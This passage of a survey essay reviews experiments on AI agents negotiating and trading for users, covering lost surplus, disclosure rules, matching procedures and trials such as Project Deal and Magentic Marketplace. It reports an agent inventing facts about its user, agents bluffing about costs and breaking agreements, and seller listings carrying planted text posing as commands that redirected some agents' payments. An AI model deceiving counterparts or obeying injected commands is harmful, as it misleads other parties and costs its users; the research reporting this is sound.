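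Part of the delay came from the sellers' opening offers. When the buyer opened, its offer usually revealed its demand. High-demand buyers proposed 77.8 units on average, and low-demand buyers proposed 41.6. When the seller opened, it proposed 60.5 units on average, which is close to the midpoint between the two demands and suits neither type of buyer. An ideal seller instead learns the buyer's demand by making an offer that only a high-demand buyer will accept. A refusal then reveals low demand, and the two sides can settle in the next round.

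Not counting the cost of delay, the language models lost about 4.6% of the surplus. Unsuitable contract terms accounted for 2.9 percentage points of this, failed deals for 1.1, and deals in which one side could expect to lose money for 0.6. Although the prompts told agents to refuse loss-making deals, baseline models accepted such deals in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-tier models in 0.6%, and flagship models in none. An agent that accepts a loss has misjudged its own payoff, so these cases have little to do with how well it reads the other side's preferences.

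The buyers' share of the surplus varied with the company that made the model, averaging 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, was also the weakest seller against the other companies' flagships, keeping 27% of the surplus. The main model in the car sale was another Qwen model, so its sellers' concessions may be partly specific to that family, although DeepSeek's sellers also made concessions.

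*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares language models with statistical agents and people in a simpler game. Groups of three trade coloured chips over nine turns, without talking. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them according to their gains. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of statistical agents.

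A statistical agent starts with every valuation the others might have and rules some out after each response. If a player refuses to give one green chip for a red one, for example, the agent rules out any value above 50 cents for red to that player. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The table gives the share of the maximum possible gain that each kind of group achieved.

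| Chip colours | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Statistical agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| Three | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| Four | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

With three or four colours, the statistical agents clearly outperformed GPT-4o, even though both could see the same trades and refusals. This suggests that GPT-4o didn't use some of the useful information it had, but the game doesn't show whether it failed to form the right beliefs or failed to act on them. The language models also proposed trades that lost them money, which explains some of the gap.

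The statistical agents also had the advantage of playing only against each other, so their assumption that others would accept any profitable trade was correct. People sometimes refuse profitable trades that seem unfair. Even the statistical agents fell 20–27% short of the maximum that a planner could achieve by knowing every valuation and reallocating the chips at once.

### Do stronger models waste less?

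GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and some later models do much better. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a job-offer exercise from a business-school course, with private preferences and up to six rounds of free conversation, and measured the share of the largest possible joint gain that each pair achieved. Twenty-three pairs of trained MBA students averaged 87.4%. Pairs of GPT-5 agents averaged 96.0%, significantly more than the students. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents averaged 80.0% and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 75.4%, both significantly less than the students.

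An added scaffold of extra steps prompted the agents to track the other side's preferences and plan each round. It raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86.0% but made little difference to GPT-5. Explicit tracking and planning can therefore make up for some of what a model fails to do unprompted, although the gain from the full scaffold combines the effects of both. The template in the car sale offered less help because it required agents to state a trade but not to track what they had learned.

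These scores may overstate how well language models do in general. Zhu and colleagues screened 326 models and kept only those that passed, and one requirement was reaching a valid agreement in this same exercise. Still, the results show that language models can negotiate without large losses, and that results from one model should not be applied to all of them.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) calculates the other side's likely preferences from the offers in a negotiation and clues in the conversation, instead of leaving the inference to a language model. This led to better negotiation results than using the offers alone or asking a language model directly. But the method assumes that everyone speaks sincerely, so an agent that bluffs could mislead it.

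### What a payoff table leaves out

These experiments don't measure any losses that misspecification would add. A user who types "get me a decent package" hasn't said how many days of holiday a higher salary is worth, so an agent negotiating for that user may trade away something the user wanted even if it understands the other side's preferences perfectly.

The tables also simplify what people want. In *Mind or Message?* and the car sale, a deal's value is the sum of separate values for its terms. A real candidate might accept a late start date only if a signing bonus covers the gap, and might not realise this until someone proposes the date. Real negotiators may also get a better offer elsewhere during the talks, or care about their relationship after the deal. They may also disagree about the facts, as agents can in the resource-sharing game of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*.

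In other respects, artificial tables may make agents look worse than they would be in practice. A random table can give a car dealer a strong preference for selling a blue truck, and a model's general knowledge of car dealers doesn't help it guess that. Projection may also do less harm outside the laboratory, because people often want similar things, such as a quick handover or a reliable delivery date. One person's wishes can therefore be some evidence, though weak, of another's.

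Unlike a table, a real user can also answer questions and reject a draft agreement, but this helps only if the user notices that something is wrong. *Mind or Message?* warns that users would not detect the wasted value by reading the transcripts, because the agents were polite, made concessions and nearly always reached a deal. It recommends judging such systems by comparing their deals with the other possible deals. That comparison requires both sides' preferences in numerical form, which a firm using a negotiating agent will rarely have.

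## Experiments on talk, disclosure and the rules of bargaining

Agents can waste much of a deal's value even when they know what the other side wants, so designers have reason to consider the platform's rules as well. These rules set whether agents may talk before they act, what they must disclose, and how their choices determine the outcome. Several experiments in 2026 changed these rules while keeping the agents and their payoffs the same.

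### Talking before a shared purchase

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* uses a four-round game in which two agents buy from a common pool of, for example, 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Wood costs 1 a unit, stone 1.5 and gold 3, and each agent can spend up to 18 on at most two of the three resources. Each agent has three private projects, such as one that turns 5 wood and 1 stone into 9 points, and can repeat a project as often as its purchases allow. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then buy at the same time. If their combined demand for any resource exceeds the supply, neither agent scores that round.

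The researchers measured how far the agents' goals conflict by dividing their highest possible combined score by the sum of the highest scores each could get with the pool to itself. At a ratio of 1, both agents can get their best result at once. At 0.5, the strongest conflict in the experiment, their combined score can reach only half the sum of their best results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in all six pairings, including each model with a copy of itself. The researchers used only scenarios that every model had solved alone with both agents' projects in view, so the puzzles were not too hard for the models.

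Talk helped at every level of conflict. The table compares agents playing with copies of themselves. "Joint score" is their total as a share of the best possible total.

| Ratio | Joint score, no talk | Joint score, talk | Rounds annulled, no talk | Rounds annulled, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

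These messages were cheap talk, which in theory works best when the agents' interests coincide. Here both agents wanted to avoid an annulled round, even when they disagreed about who should get the stone.

Under the strongest conflict, agents that could talk still overdrew the pool in 24.7% of rounds across all six pairings. Sonnet and GPT-5 mini did so in only 10.6% of rounds when they played each other, compared with 30.0% for Sonnet and 22.7% for GPT-5 mini when each played a copy of itself. The researchers suggest that differences in behaviour help agents coordinate when their goals clash.

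### Agreements that agents do not carry out

Some rounds failed after the agents had agreed on a workable plan. In one, GPT-5 mini suggested that each agent take 5 stone. Its partner replied that it needed little stone, and offered to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave GPT-5 mini 8 stone and 2 wood. GPT-5 mini checked that these amounts matched the supply, accepted, and bought its agreed share. The partner then worked out its purchase from scratch, calculated that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, for 18 points instead of 9, and bought 10. Together the agents had asked for 12 wood when only 10 was available, so each scored 0 instead of 9.

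The researchers call this "proposer amnesia", because the partner's private notes never mention the split it had proposed. The notes do mention the stone that the agents had discussed, so the partner had retained some of the conversation, but they leave out the limit on its own purchase. In another game, an agent proposed taking 6 of the 10 stone and then took all 10 after its partner had finalised a purchase based on the proposal. That looks more like a broken promise than a forgotten one, although it also earned the agent nothing. The researchers say they have not yet distinguished misunderstanding from deliberate defection.

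The researchers used a language model to label the conversations and checked its labels against human judgements in 40 rounds. The model labelled 41.7% of annulled rounds as containing an abandoned agreement, compared with 7.4% of rounds with the best possible total. The researchers attribute many of the abandoned agreements to a failure to connect a stated quantity with the later purchase.

They also identify three other ways in which agents fell short:

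- **No shared history.** In half of the games, one agent's memory of earlier rounds disappeared before each new round. Qwen pairs then reached the best total less often, by 7.7 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini pairs by 6.3 points. Sonnet pairs did slightly better without the memory, perhaps because they talked for longer.
- **Attachment to an early plan.** When a plan was workable but below the best total, agents repeated it exactly in the next round 29.2% of the time. The rate was 40.7% when both agents remembered the earlier rounds and 15.9% when one did not, so a shared history can also preserve a poor plan.
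- **Equal splits.** Agents divided a resource equally without finding out who needed it. This avoided an argument, and usually an annulled round, but often left both agents with material they couldn't use.

An outcome can be efficient even when the joint score is below 100%. In the round with the wood and stone, the best possible total was 19, with 12 points for one agent and 7 for the other. The agents agreed on a plan that gave them 9 each, which scores only 95%, but no other plan would have been better for both. They could have shared larger totals by taking turns over several rounds, but agents alternated who got the higher score in every round in only 2.2% of the games where this was possible. Annulled rounds are a clearer measure of waste, because both agents would have preferred 9 points to none.

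Pairs of coding agents have similar trouble. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* reports that pairs in Khatua and colleagues' *CooperBench* (2026) performed 30% below agents working alone. The pairs sent vague messages, broke commitments and had wrong expectations about what their partner would do. Collaborators on a program want the same result, so a shared plan can fail without a conflict over payoffs.

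### What full information repaired

To find out how much of the loss came from missing information, the researchers repeated 120 games for one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini, and gave each agent a prompt that included both agents' projects.

| | Projects private | Projects open |
|---|---|---|
| Joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds annulled | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with the best total | 52.9% | 50.0% |
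| Rounds with a wasteful equal split | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

With open projects, the shortfall in the joint score fell from 20.4 to 14.7 percentage points, so missing information explains a little over a quarter of it. The share depends on the setting. Under the strongest conflict, the shortfall fell from 21.9 to 11.0 points when both agents remembered earlier rounds, but only from 30.0 to 26.5 when only one did.

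Disclosure almost eliminated mistaken beliefs about the task or the partner. The automated judge found them in 37.5% of rounds before disclosure and 1.0% after. Disclosure also removed most of the wasteful equal splits, but it did not reduce broken agreements. Agents became more likely to stick to a poor plan, perhaps because they settled on one early and saw no reason to reconsider it.

Other pairings might benefit more or less. The researchers say they chose this one because it was the weakest mixed pairing under strong conflict, which would make the test cautious. But in their own figures, Qwen and Sonnet had a lower joint score, 63.8% compared with 74.0% for the pairing they tested.

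Two simpler changes, tested on Qwen and Sonnet in 20 games each, had opposite effects. Instructing the agents to begin by sharing their projects raised the proportion of rounds with the best total from 20.7% to 28.8%. Instructing them to reason about the other side's goals lowered it to 16.3%. These figures are rough because there were so few games, but they don't support the idea that telling agents to reason about each other's goals is enough.

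### When exact values price a deal out of existence

In the pool game, agents mostly needed to know about each other's projects to avoid a collision. In a market, an agent can use the same kind of knowledge to work out how much more it can demand. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in three kinds of market at three levels of disclosure, mostly with copies of the same model on every side.

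| Market | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in two resources | Own values | Also which resource the other side prefers | Also the other side's exact values |
| Sale of one item | Own limit | Also whether a worthwhile deal exists | Also the other side's limit |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers | Own limit | Also the order of all buyers' and sellers' limits | Also everyone's exact limits |

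The damage is clearest in the auction. Each buyer submits one bid and each seller one asking price, and neither can revise it. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next-highest bid with the next-lowest asking price, and so on. In that order, each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, until a pair's bid is lower than its asking price and trading stops.

When agents learned the exact limits instead of only their order, all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash realised less of the possible gain. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% to 64.1%, Grok 4.7 from 97.4% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.1 from 98.9% to 91.0%. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gain. But sellers on every model now asked for more above their costs, and buyers on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid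 further below their limits.

Agents can miscoordinate even when each knows the other's limit, as when the bicycle seller's agent insists on 55 and the buyer's agent on 45. An agent that knows only which limit is higher is less sure how much it can demand, which probably makes it more careful.

If everyone's limits were disclosed, a platform could achieve the full gains from trade by setting each price between the buyer's and seller's limits. The auction instead let agents use the information to gamble on a better price.

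### More agreement, less balance

Agents were less likely to lose a deal this way when they had time to respond, as in the sale of one item, where they could exchange up to six messages. Full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80% to 100%, but sellers who made the first offer then took 98.7% of the surplus on average. Erdogan and colleagues score each sale from the product of the two sides' gains, so that an equal division scores 1 and no deal scores 0. For the bicycle, a price of 50 would score 1 and a price of 41 would score 0.19. Full disclosure lowered Grok 4.7's score from 0.71 to 0.17 but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83.

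Under full disclosure, Grok's agents always reached a deal and wasted nothing, so their lower score reflects less fairness, not less efficiency. A platform that wanted only to prevent failed sales would choose full disclosure for Grok, but one that also cared about fairness might not.

The results for trade in two resources should be read with the same caution. With exact values instead of rankings, GPT-6 Sol's total gain fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. One market in the experiment shows how better information can lower the total. Agent A has 2 units of X and 1 of Y, and values them at 5 and 95 a unit. Agent B has 1 unit of X and 2 of Y, and values them at 55 and 45.

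| Trade | A gains | B gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 2 X for 2 Y | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| A gives 2 X for 1 Y | 85 | 65 | 150 |

If B knows only that A prefers Y, it can't tell whether A would accept half as much Y for the same amount of X. With A's exact values, B can see that A would still gain 85. In markets where B had more room for such demands, GPT-6 Sol's agents made 1.50 counteroffers of this kind per negotiation under full disclosure, compared with 0.63 under coarse disclosure. Measured as a share of the maximum total, B's average gain rose by 11.1 points and A's fell by 22.5.

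The smaller trade is efficient if the agents can exchange only X and Y, because B prefers it to the larger one. If A could also pay B 50 in money to make the larger trade, A would gain 130 and B would gain 70, so both would do better than with the smaller trade. The experiment did not allow payments, so part of the loss it measured is redistribution that the agents could not avoid.

Disclosure is more useful in more complicated markets. With ten resources instead of two, full disclosure raised the total gain for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. A larger market has many more possible exchanges, so exact values are more useful for finding a good one. Longer conversations can partly replace disclosure. Extending them from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's total gain by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8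 points under full disclosure.

### Telling a mediator instead

Sharing exact values does less harm when the recipient has no stake in the division. In 30 of the trade markets, Erdogan and colleagues added a third copy of the model as a mediator, with instructions to maximise the total gain. It proposed a trade, and each agent accepted or refused in private. Given everyone's exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum with all four models in this test. When the same models negotiated directly, they did better with rankings than with exact values.

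When the mediator knew only the agents' preference rankings, or less, direct negotiation produced larger gains than mediation, since the agents could learn about each other by talking and the mediator couldn't. The mediator also had a different objective and procedure from the negotiators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving the information to a mediator.

The researchers gave the mediator the true values, but on a real platform the agents would have to report them. A mediator therefore corrects the effect of open values on the negotiators' demands, but does not solve the problem of honest reporting that Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed.

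### Agents that ignore their own limits

Some failures were unrelated to what the agents knew about each other. In one sale between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the seller's cost was 35 and the item was worth 41.4 to the buyer. Both agents knew that some price would benefit both sides, but neither knew the other's limit. The seller's agent asked for 70, the buyer's agent offered 32, and the seller's agent came down to 55. The buyer's agent accepted, although in its private explanation it had calculated a loss of 13.6 and concluded that it should refuse. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the sale, so neither side gained anything, although both would have gained at a price of 38.

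Sonnet agents tried to accept a losing price in 8 of 90 negotiations under the least disclosure, 5 of 90 under coarse disclosure and none under full disclosure. In 11 of these 13 cases, the agent recommended refusal in its written explanation. The safeguard protected the buyer from a loss but could not secure a good deal. Full disclosure may have helped simply because a seller's agent that can see the buyer's limit has no reason to ask for a price above it.

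A bluff caused a different failure in a sale between a Sonnet seller and a GPT-5.1 buyer. The seller's cost was 22.4 and the buyer's limit was 26.6. When the buyer's agent offered 25, the seller's agent privately noted a profit of 2.6 but replied that the price was below its cost. The buyer's agent privately noted that the seller's cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller's agent again claimed the price was below its cost and refused, giving up a profit of 3.6. Full disclosure would have exposed the bluff, but in other negotiations it encouraged harder demands.

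### Replacing negotiation with a matching procedure

A platform can replace negotiation by collecting everyone's preferences and calculating the outcome. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared the two approaches in markets without prices, such as the assignment of job seekers to companies. Each market had five agents on each side, and each agent had a ranking of the possible partners. Every agent knew all the rankings, so private information could not explain a bad result. The models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

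Free negotiation lasted up to 30 rounds. Job seekers' agents could talk to companies' agents or apply for a job, and companies' agents could accept or reject applications. In one version, the researchers paired the agents at random each round. In the other, job seekers' agents chose whom to approach.

The main alternative was deferred acceptance, a procedure that Gale and Shapley proposed in 1962. Each job seeker submits a ranking, and the procedure then runs as follows:

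1. Every job seeker applies to the company at the top of their ranking.
2. Each company provisionally keeps its favourite applicant and rejects the rest.
3. Every rejected job seeker applies to the next company on their ranking, and companies may drop an earlier applicant for a better one.
4. When nobody has another application to make, the provisional matches become final.

If the rankings are correct, the result is stable, meaning that no job seeker and company would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. This is because any company that a job seeker prefers to their assigned one has already rejected them for someone it likes more. In these markets, every stable matching is efficient when both sides' preferences count. An unstable matching can also be efficient, since a pair that breaks away may leave others worse off.

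Hoshino and colleagues ran each combination of procedure, model, set of preferences and market description 100 times. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of runs in every combination. Free negotiation with random pairing never exceeded 60%. When job seekers' agents chose whom to approach, the rate was mostly below 70% but reached 99–100% in three combinations. Negotiation can therefore work very well in easy markets, but deferred acceptance was far more dependable, probably in part because it keeps every match provisional until the end, so an early acceptance can't shut out a better partner.

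In a still simpler procedure, job seekers take turns in random order, each choosing from the remaining companies. In at least 99% of runs, no reassignment could have helped one job seeker without hurting another. Free negotiation with random pairing met that standard in at most 46% of runs. But the standard doesn't account for the companies' preferences, and the procedure does nothing to make matchings stable.

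Some agents submitted false rankings even when they could not gain by it. In "top trading cycles", each job seeker points to their favourite company and each company points to its favourite job seeker. Wherever the pointers form a loop, every job seeker in it gets the company they point to, and the rest repeat the process. No job seeker can gain by submitting a false ranking, and correct rankings always give an efficient result for the job seekers. Yet in some versions of the job market, fewer than half of the runs were efficient for them, so some agents must have submitted false rankings.

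Hoshino and colleagues report that the agents submitted their true rankings substantially more often than human subjects did under deferred acceptance and a variant of it. The human data come from an earlier experiment, in which only 45–55% of people ranked truthfully under deferred acceptance, although lying could not help them.

### Fixed message formats and a sealed auction

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a lighter intervention for agents that communicate through A2A, a standard for messages between agents. A2A specifies how messages travel but doesn't check whether the resulting deal makes sense. Their framework adds a fixed format for offers and acceptances. Before each message is delivered, a checker rejects it if it breaks the rules, for example by making an offer out of turn or allocating more than is available.

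They also report results from 30 trials per condition with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Two agents divided 100 units of item A and 100 units of item B. The first agent valued A at 2 a unit and B at 1, and the second valued A at 1 and B at 2. The best division gives each agent all of the item it prefers, for a total value of 400. An equal split of both items gives 300, or 75% of that maximum. The table shows the average total value of completed deals as a share of 400.

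| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed format with checker | 78.2% | 82.8% |

Both models reached agreement in 100% of trials with the fixed format. In free conversation, the software recorded agreement in 90% of Llama 3.1's trials and 93.3% of Llama 4's. This small improvement is partly an artefact, because the researchers read the three Llama 3.1 conversations recorded as failures and found that two had ended in agreements the software had missed.

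The format improved the terms of the deals much less. Llama 3.1's deals were still worth little more than an equal split, and Llama 4's captured only about a third of the extra value available from trading. The checker made results less variable but did not consistently improve them. It can detect invalid offers, but it does not flag an offer to split everything in half, because that offer is valid.

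In a second task, three agents submitted sealed bids for an item worth 40, 65 and 90 to them. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. An agent's bid therefore determined whether it won but not what it paid, so no agent could do better than to bid its true value. With both models, the item went to the agent that valued it most in all 30 trials. Llama 4's winning bid was exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1's ranged from 75 to 100 and was 90 only once.

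Albayaydh and Zhao consider this difference their most important result, because a check on efficiency alone would have missed it. The inaccurate bids did no harm here, since any bid above 65 wins at the same price. If the second bidder had valued the item at 85, a bid of 75 would have lost. The experiment shows that a model may fail to follow the best strategy even in a simple auction, but it tested only two small models, so it can't show how common this is among stronger ones.

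In a third task, three agents had to agree on who would do which jobs, and they reached agreement in only one of 24 trials. The researchers found afterwards that their prompts did not vary between conditions as planned, and they ran out of computing quota before finishing. The result therefore provides little evidence about which rules would help.

### A sound procedure with the wrong preferences

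All these procedures work on the preferences that agents submit. Hoshino and colleagues count a ranking as true if it matches the one in the agent's prompt, and Albayaydh and Zhao do the same with the value of the item. The prompt is therefore correct by definition in these experiments, but a real principal's prompt may misstate the principal's preferences.

Suppose Ana and Ben are looking for jobs at companies X and Y. Ana would rather work for Y, which is close to her home, and Ben would rather work for X. Y prefers Ana and X prefers Ben. But Ana told her agent to look only for a high salary, so the agent ranks X first. If Ben's agent has the right ranking, deferred acceptance corrects the mistake. Both agents apply to X, X keeps Ben, and Ana goes to Y.

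Suppose that Ben's agent has also misunderstood him and ranks Y first. Ana's agent applies to X and Ben's agent applies to Y. Each company receives only one application, so Ana gets X and Ben gets Y, although both of them and both companies would prefer to swap. Either error alone would be harmless, as with the misstated floor and ceiling in the bicycle sale. Both agents reported honestly, and the matching is stable under the rankings they submitted.

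A single error can make the sealed auction fail. Suppose the third principal told its agent that the item was worth 90 but would really pay no more than 60. The agent bids 90, wins, and pays 65, so its principal loses 5. The bidder who values the item at 65 gets nothing. Both would be better off if the principal resold the item to that bidder for 62, because the principal would then lose only 3 and the bidder would gain 3.

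If a principal misstates an item's value in the prompt, honest bidding doesn't help, because the agent bids according to the wrong value and the mistake carries over to the result. A researcher who compared the bids with the prompts would record a truthful and efficient auction, and would find the error only by asking the principal what the item was worth.

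## Trials of agents that bargain from a user's instructions

To isolate the harm misspecification causes, researchers would have to know what each user really wants, vary how much of this the agent is told, and score the negotiated deals against the user's full preferences. No published study appears to do all three. Some studies vary what users tell their agents but involve no negotiation. Others let agents negotiate for real people but don't find out which deals would have suited those people best.

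### What people manage to put in a prompt

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared two ways for people to tell an AI agent what they want. They had 267 people in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants' pay depended partly on those choices. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted what each person would choose in 13 new pairs. One copy saw only the person's written instructions, and the other saw only their earlier choices.

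The copy with the instructions predicted 71% of the new choices correctly, and the copy with the earlier choices predicted 74%. This gap is less than half a choice in 13, but as few as two past choices worked as well as the written instructions. The main difficulty was putting preferences into words, since instructions written by an AI in the participants' position worked about as well as the past choices.

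Misspecification may not explain all the wrong predictions, because people don't always make the same choice twice. But the figures may also overstate how well written instructions work. Real users will sometimes submit useless prompts, and Ellis and Huang excluded six people who did, including one who left the prompt blank and one who wrote "select A".

Past choices worked better for about half of the participants, written instructions worked better for a quarter, and there was no difference for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

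The experiment involved no bargaining, but attitudes to risk matter in bargaining too, because holding out for more is a gamble. Suppose the bicycle seller, who will accept no less than 40, has an offer of 48. Her agent estimates that refusing it gives a 70% chance of getting 55 and a 30% chance of losing the sale. Accepting gains her 8, while refusing gains her 10.5 on average, so an agent that considers only the average gain refuses. If she would rather have the certain 8 but didn't say so, the agent is gambling against her wishes, and if the gamble fails, she and the buyer both lose a sale they wanted.

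Differences between users' prompts can also lead to different negotiated results. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write prompts for agents that negotiated for them in an experimental market. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* reports that the results varied more than in negotiations between people. But the wider spread may only mean that some users gained at others' expense, so it doesn't measure the two sides' combined loss.

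### A market among colleagues

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write a prompt for each person's agent and gave each person a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat software without consulting their users.

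Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to exchange the goods.

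The mixed markets show how much the model mattered.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

The median price was $12, so these differences are not trivial. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns that the price effects might be overstated if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.

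Most of the price difference is redistribution. The bike's buyer, for example, kept the $27 that the seller lost by having Haiku as an agent. The Opus agents' extra deals could indicate inefficiency if Haiku agents missed trades that both sides wanted. But Opus agents may also have taken trades that Haiku agents would otherwise have made, so stronger models would not necessarily increase the total number of deals. The real all-Opus market produced 186 of the four markets' 782 deals, so the other three averaged about 199.

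People with the weaker model mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. The survey showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. With only 28 people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Still, users who can't tell a good result from a poor one are unlikely to correct their agents' mistakes.

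### Instructions that mattered less than expected

Some participants wanted their agents to be friendly, while others wanted them to bargain hard. Telling an agent to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or how much buyers paid. Sellers who wanted aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Controlling for asking price reduced the difference to about $1, which was not significant.

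So the agents seem to have responded more to the prices in their instructions than to the tone. The evidence is limited, because participants chose their own instructions, and sellers who asked for more may have had better items. Anthropic also notes that its result is in some tension with that of Imas and colleagues, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. The results may differ because Anthropic built its prompts from interviews, which could have evened out differences in how well people write prompts.

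Agents followed some style instructions closely. One participant asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent kept up the act throughout its negotiations. Another agent invented facts about its user's life, telling its counterpart that it had been busy moving into a new place. This did no harm in a conversation about borrowing a dog for a day, but an invented delivery date could ruin a deal.

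One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but was missing a fact that made the purchase nearly worthless. Anthropic notes that the short interviews often produced little detail and that users couldn't intervene.

A purchase like this can be inefficient even though both agents agreed to it. Suppose the price was 50, the seller would have accepted 30, and a second snowboard was worth nothing to the buyer. Then the seller gained 20 and the buyer lost 50. Both would have been better off if the seller had kept the snowboard and the buyer had simply paid the seller 25. A question such as "Do you already own one?" would have avoided the loss without that payment.

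The trial measured prices, numbers of deals and satisfaction, but not the trades that the agents missed. Participants could report being happy with a sale even if another colleague wanted the item more or would have paid more for it. The interviews recorded sellers' lowest acceptable prices, but nobody tested whether those were the sellers' true limits. The participants were volunteers from the developer's staff, trading with each other using money the company had given them. Strangers with more at stake might give different instructions and be harder to satisfy.

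### Simulated customers with complete instructions

Researchers can measure missed opportunities if they invent the customers, because they then know what each customer wants. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which some agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent received the full list and the items' average price.

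The researchers valued a meal at twice the average price of the dish if it met all of the customer's requirements, and at nothing otherwise. For example, if the average price was 11, a satisfactory meal was worth 22, so a customer who paid 10 for it gained 12. A customer who wanted outdoor seating but paid 9 at a restaurant without it lost 9. The researchers compared the customers' total gain with the highest total the market allowed.

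When the software gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. In the larger restaurant market, lengthening the list from three results to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many the search returned.

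Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time depending on the model and market, and they rarely chose the third. If a later offer is better, this can cause two kinds of loss. The customer may pay more than necessary for a suitable meal, which transfers money to the restaurant. Or the customer may buy an unsuitable meal when another restaurant could have supplied the right one, so a better sale is lost. The measure of customers' gains combines these losses.

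Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. Each agent had complete instructions, so its user could not have prevented these losses by describing the order better. In the same trial, however, some simulated businesses interfered with correct instructions by adding text to their descriptions that posed as a command to choose them. This text often redirected all payments by agents based on GPT-4o and two smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every such attempt.

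These were 2025 models with fairly simple agent software, so current agents may search better. Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people involved, particularly in high-stakes purchases.

### Does asking the user help?

In theory, an agent can avoid a bad deal by consulting its principal, if it asks the right question in time. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how consultation changes negotiations by running 11,200 of them with eight models in seven games. The games included selling a bicycle, splitting $100, agreeing on an engineer's pay and dividing camping supplies.

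In half of the main comparison, each agent had its user's payoffs in its prompt and negotiated alone. In the other half, one side's agent had a user to talk to instead. This user gave instructions at the start, answered questions during the negotiation and had to approve the final deal. The user knew the payoffs but couldn't see the agents' conversation.

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated all the users, so they had an exact value for each deal, which real users seldom have.

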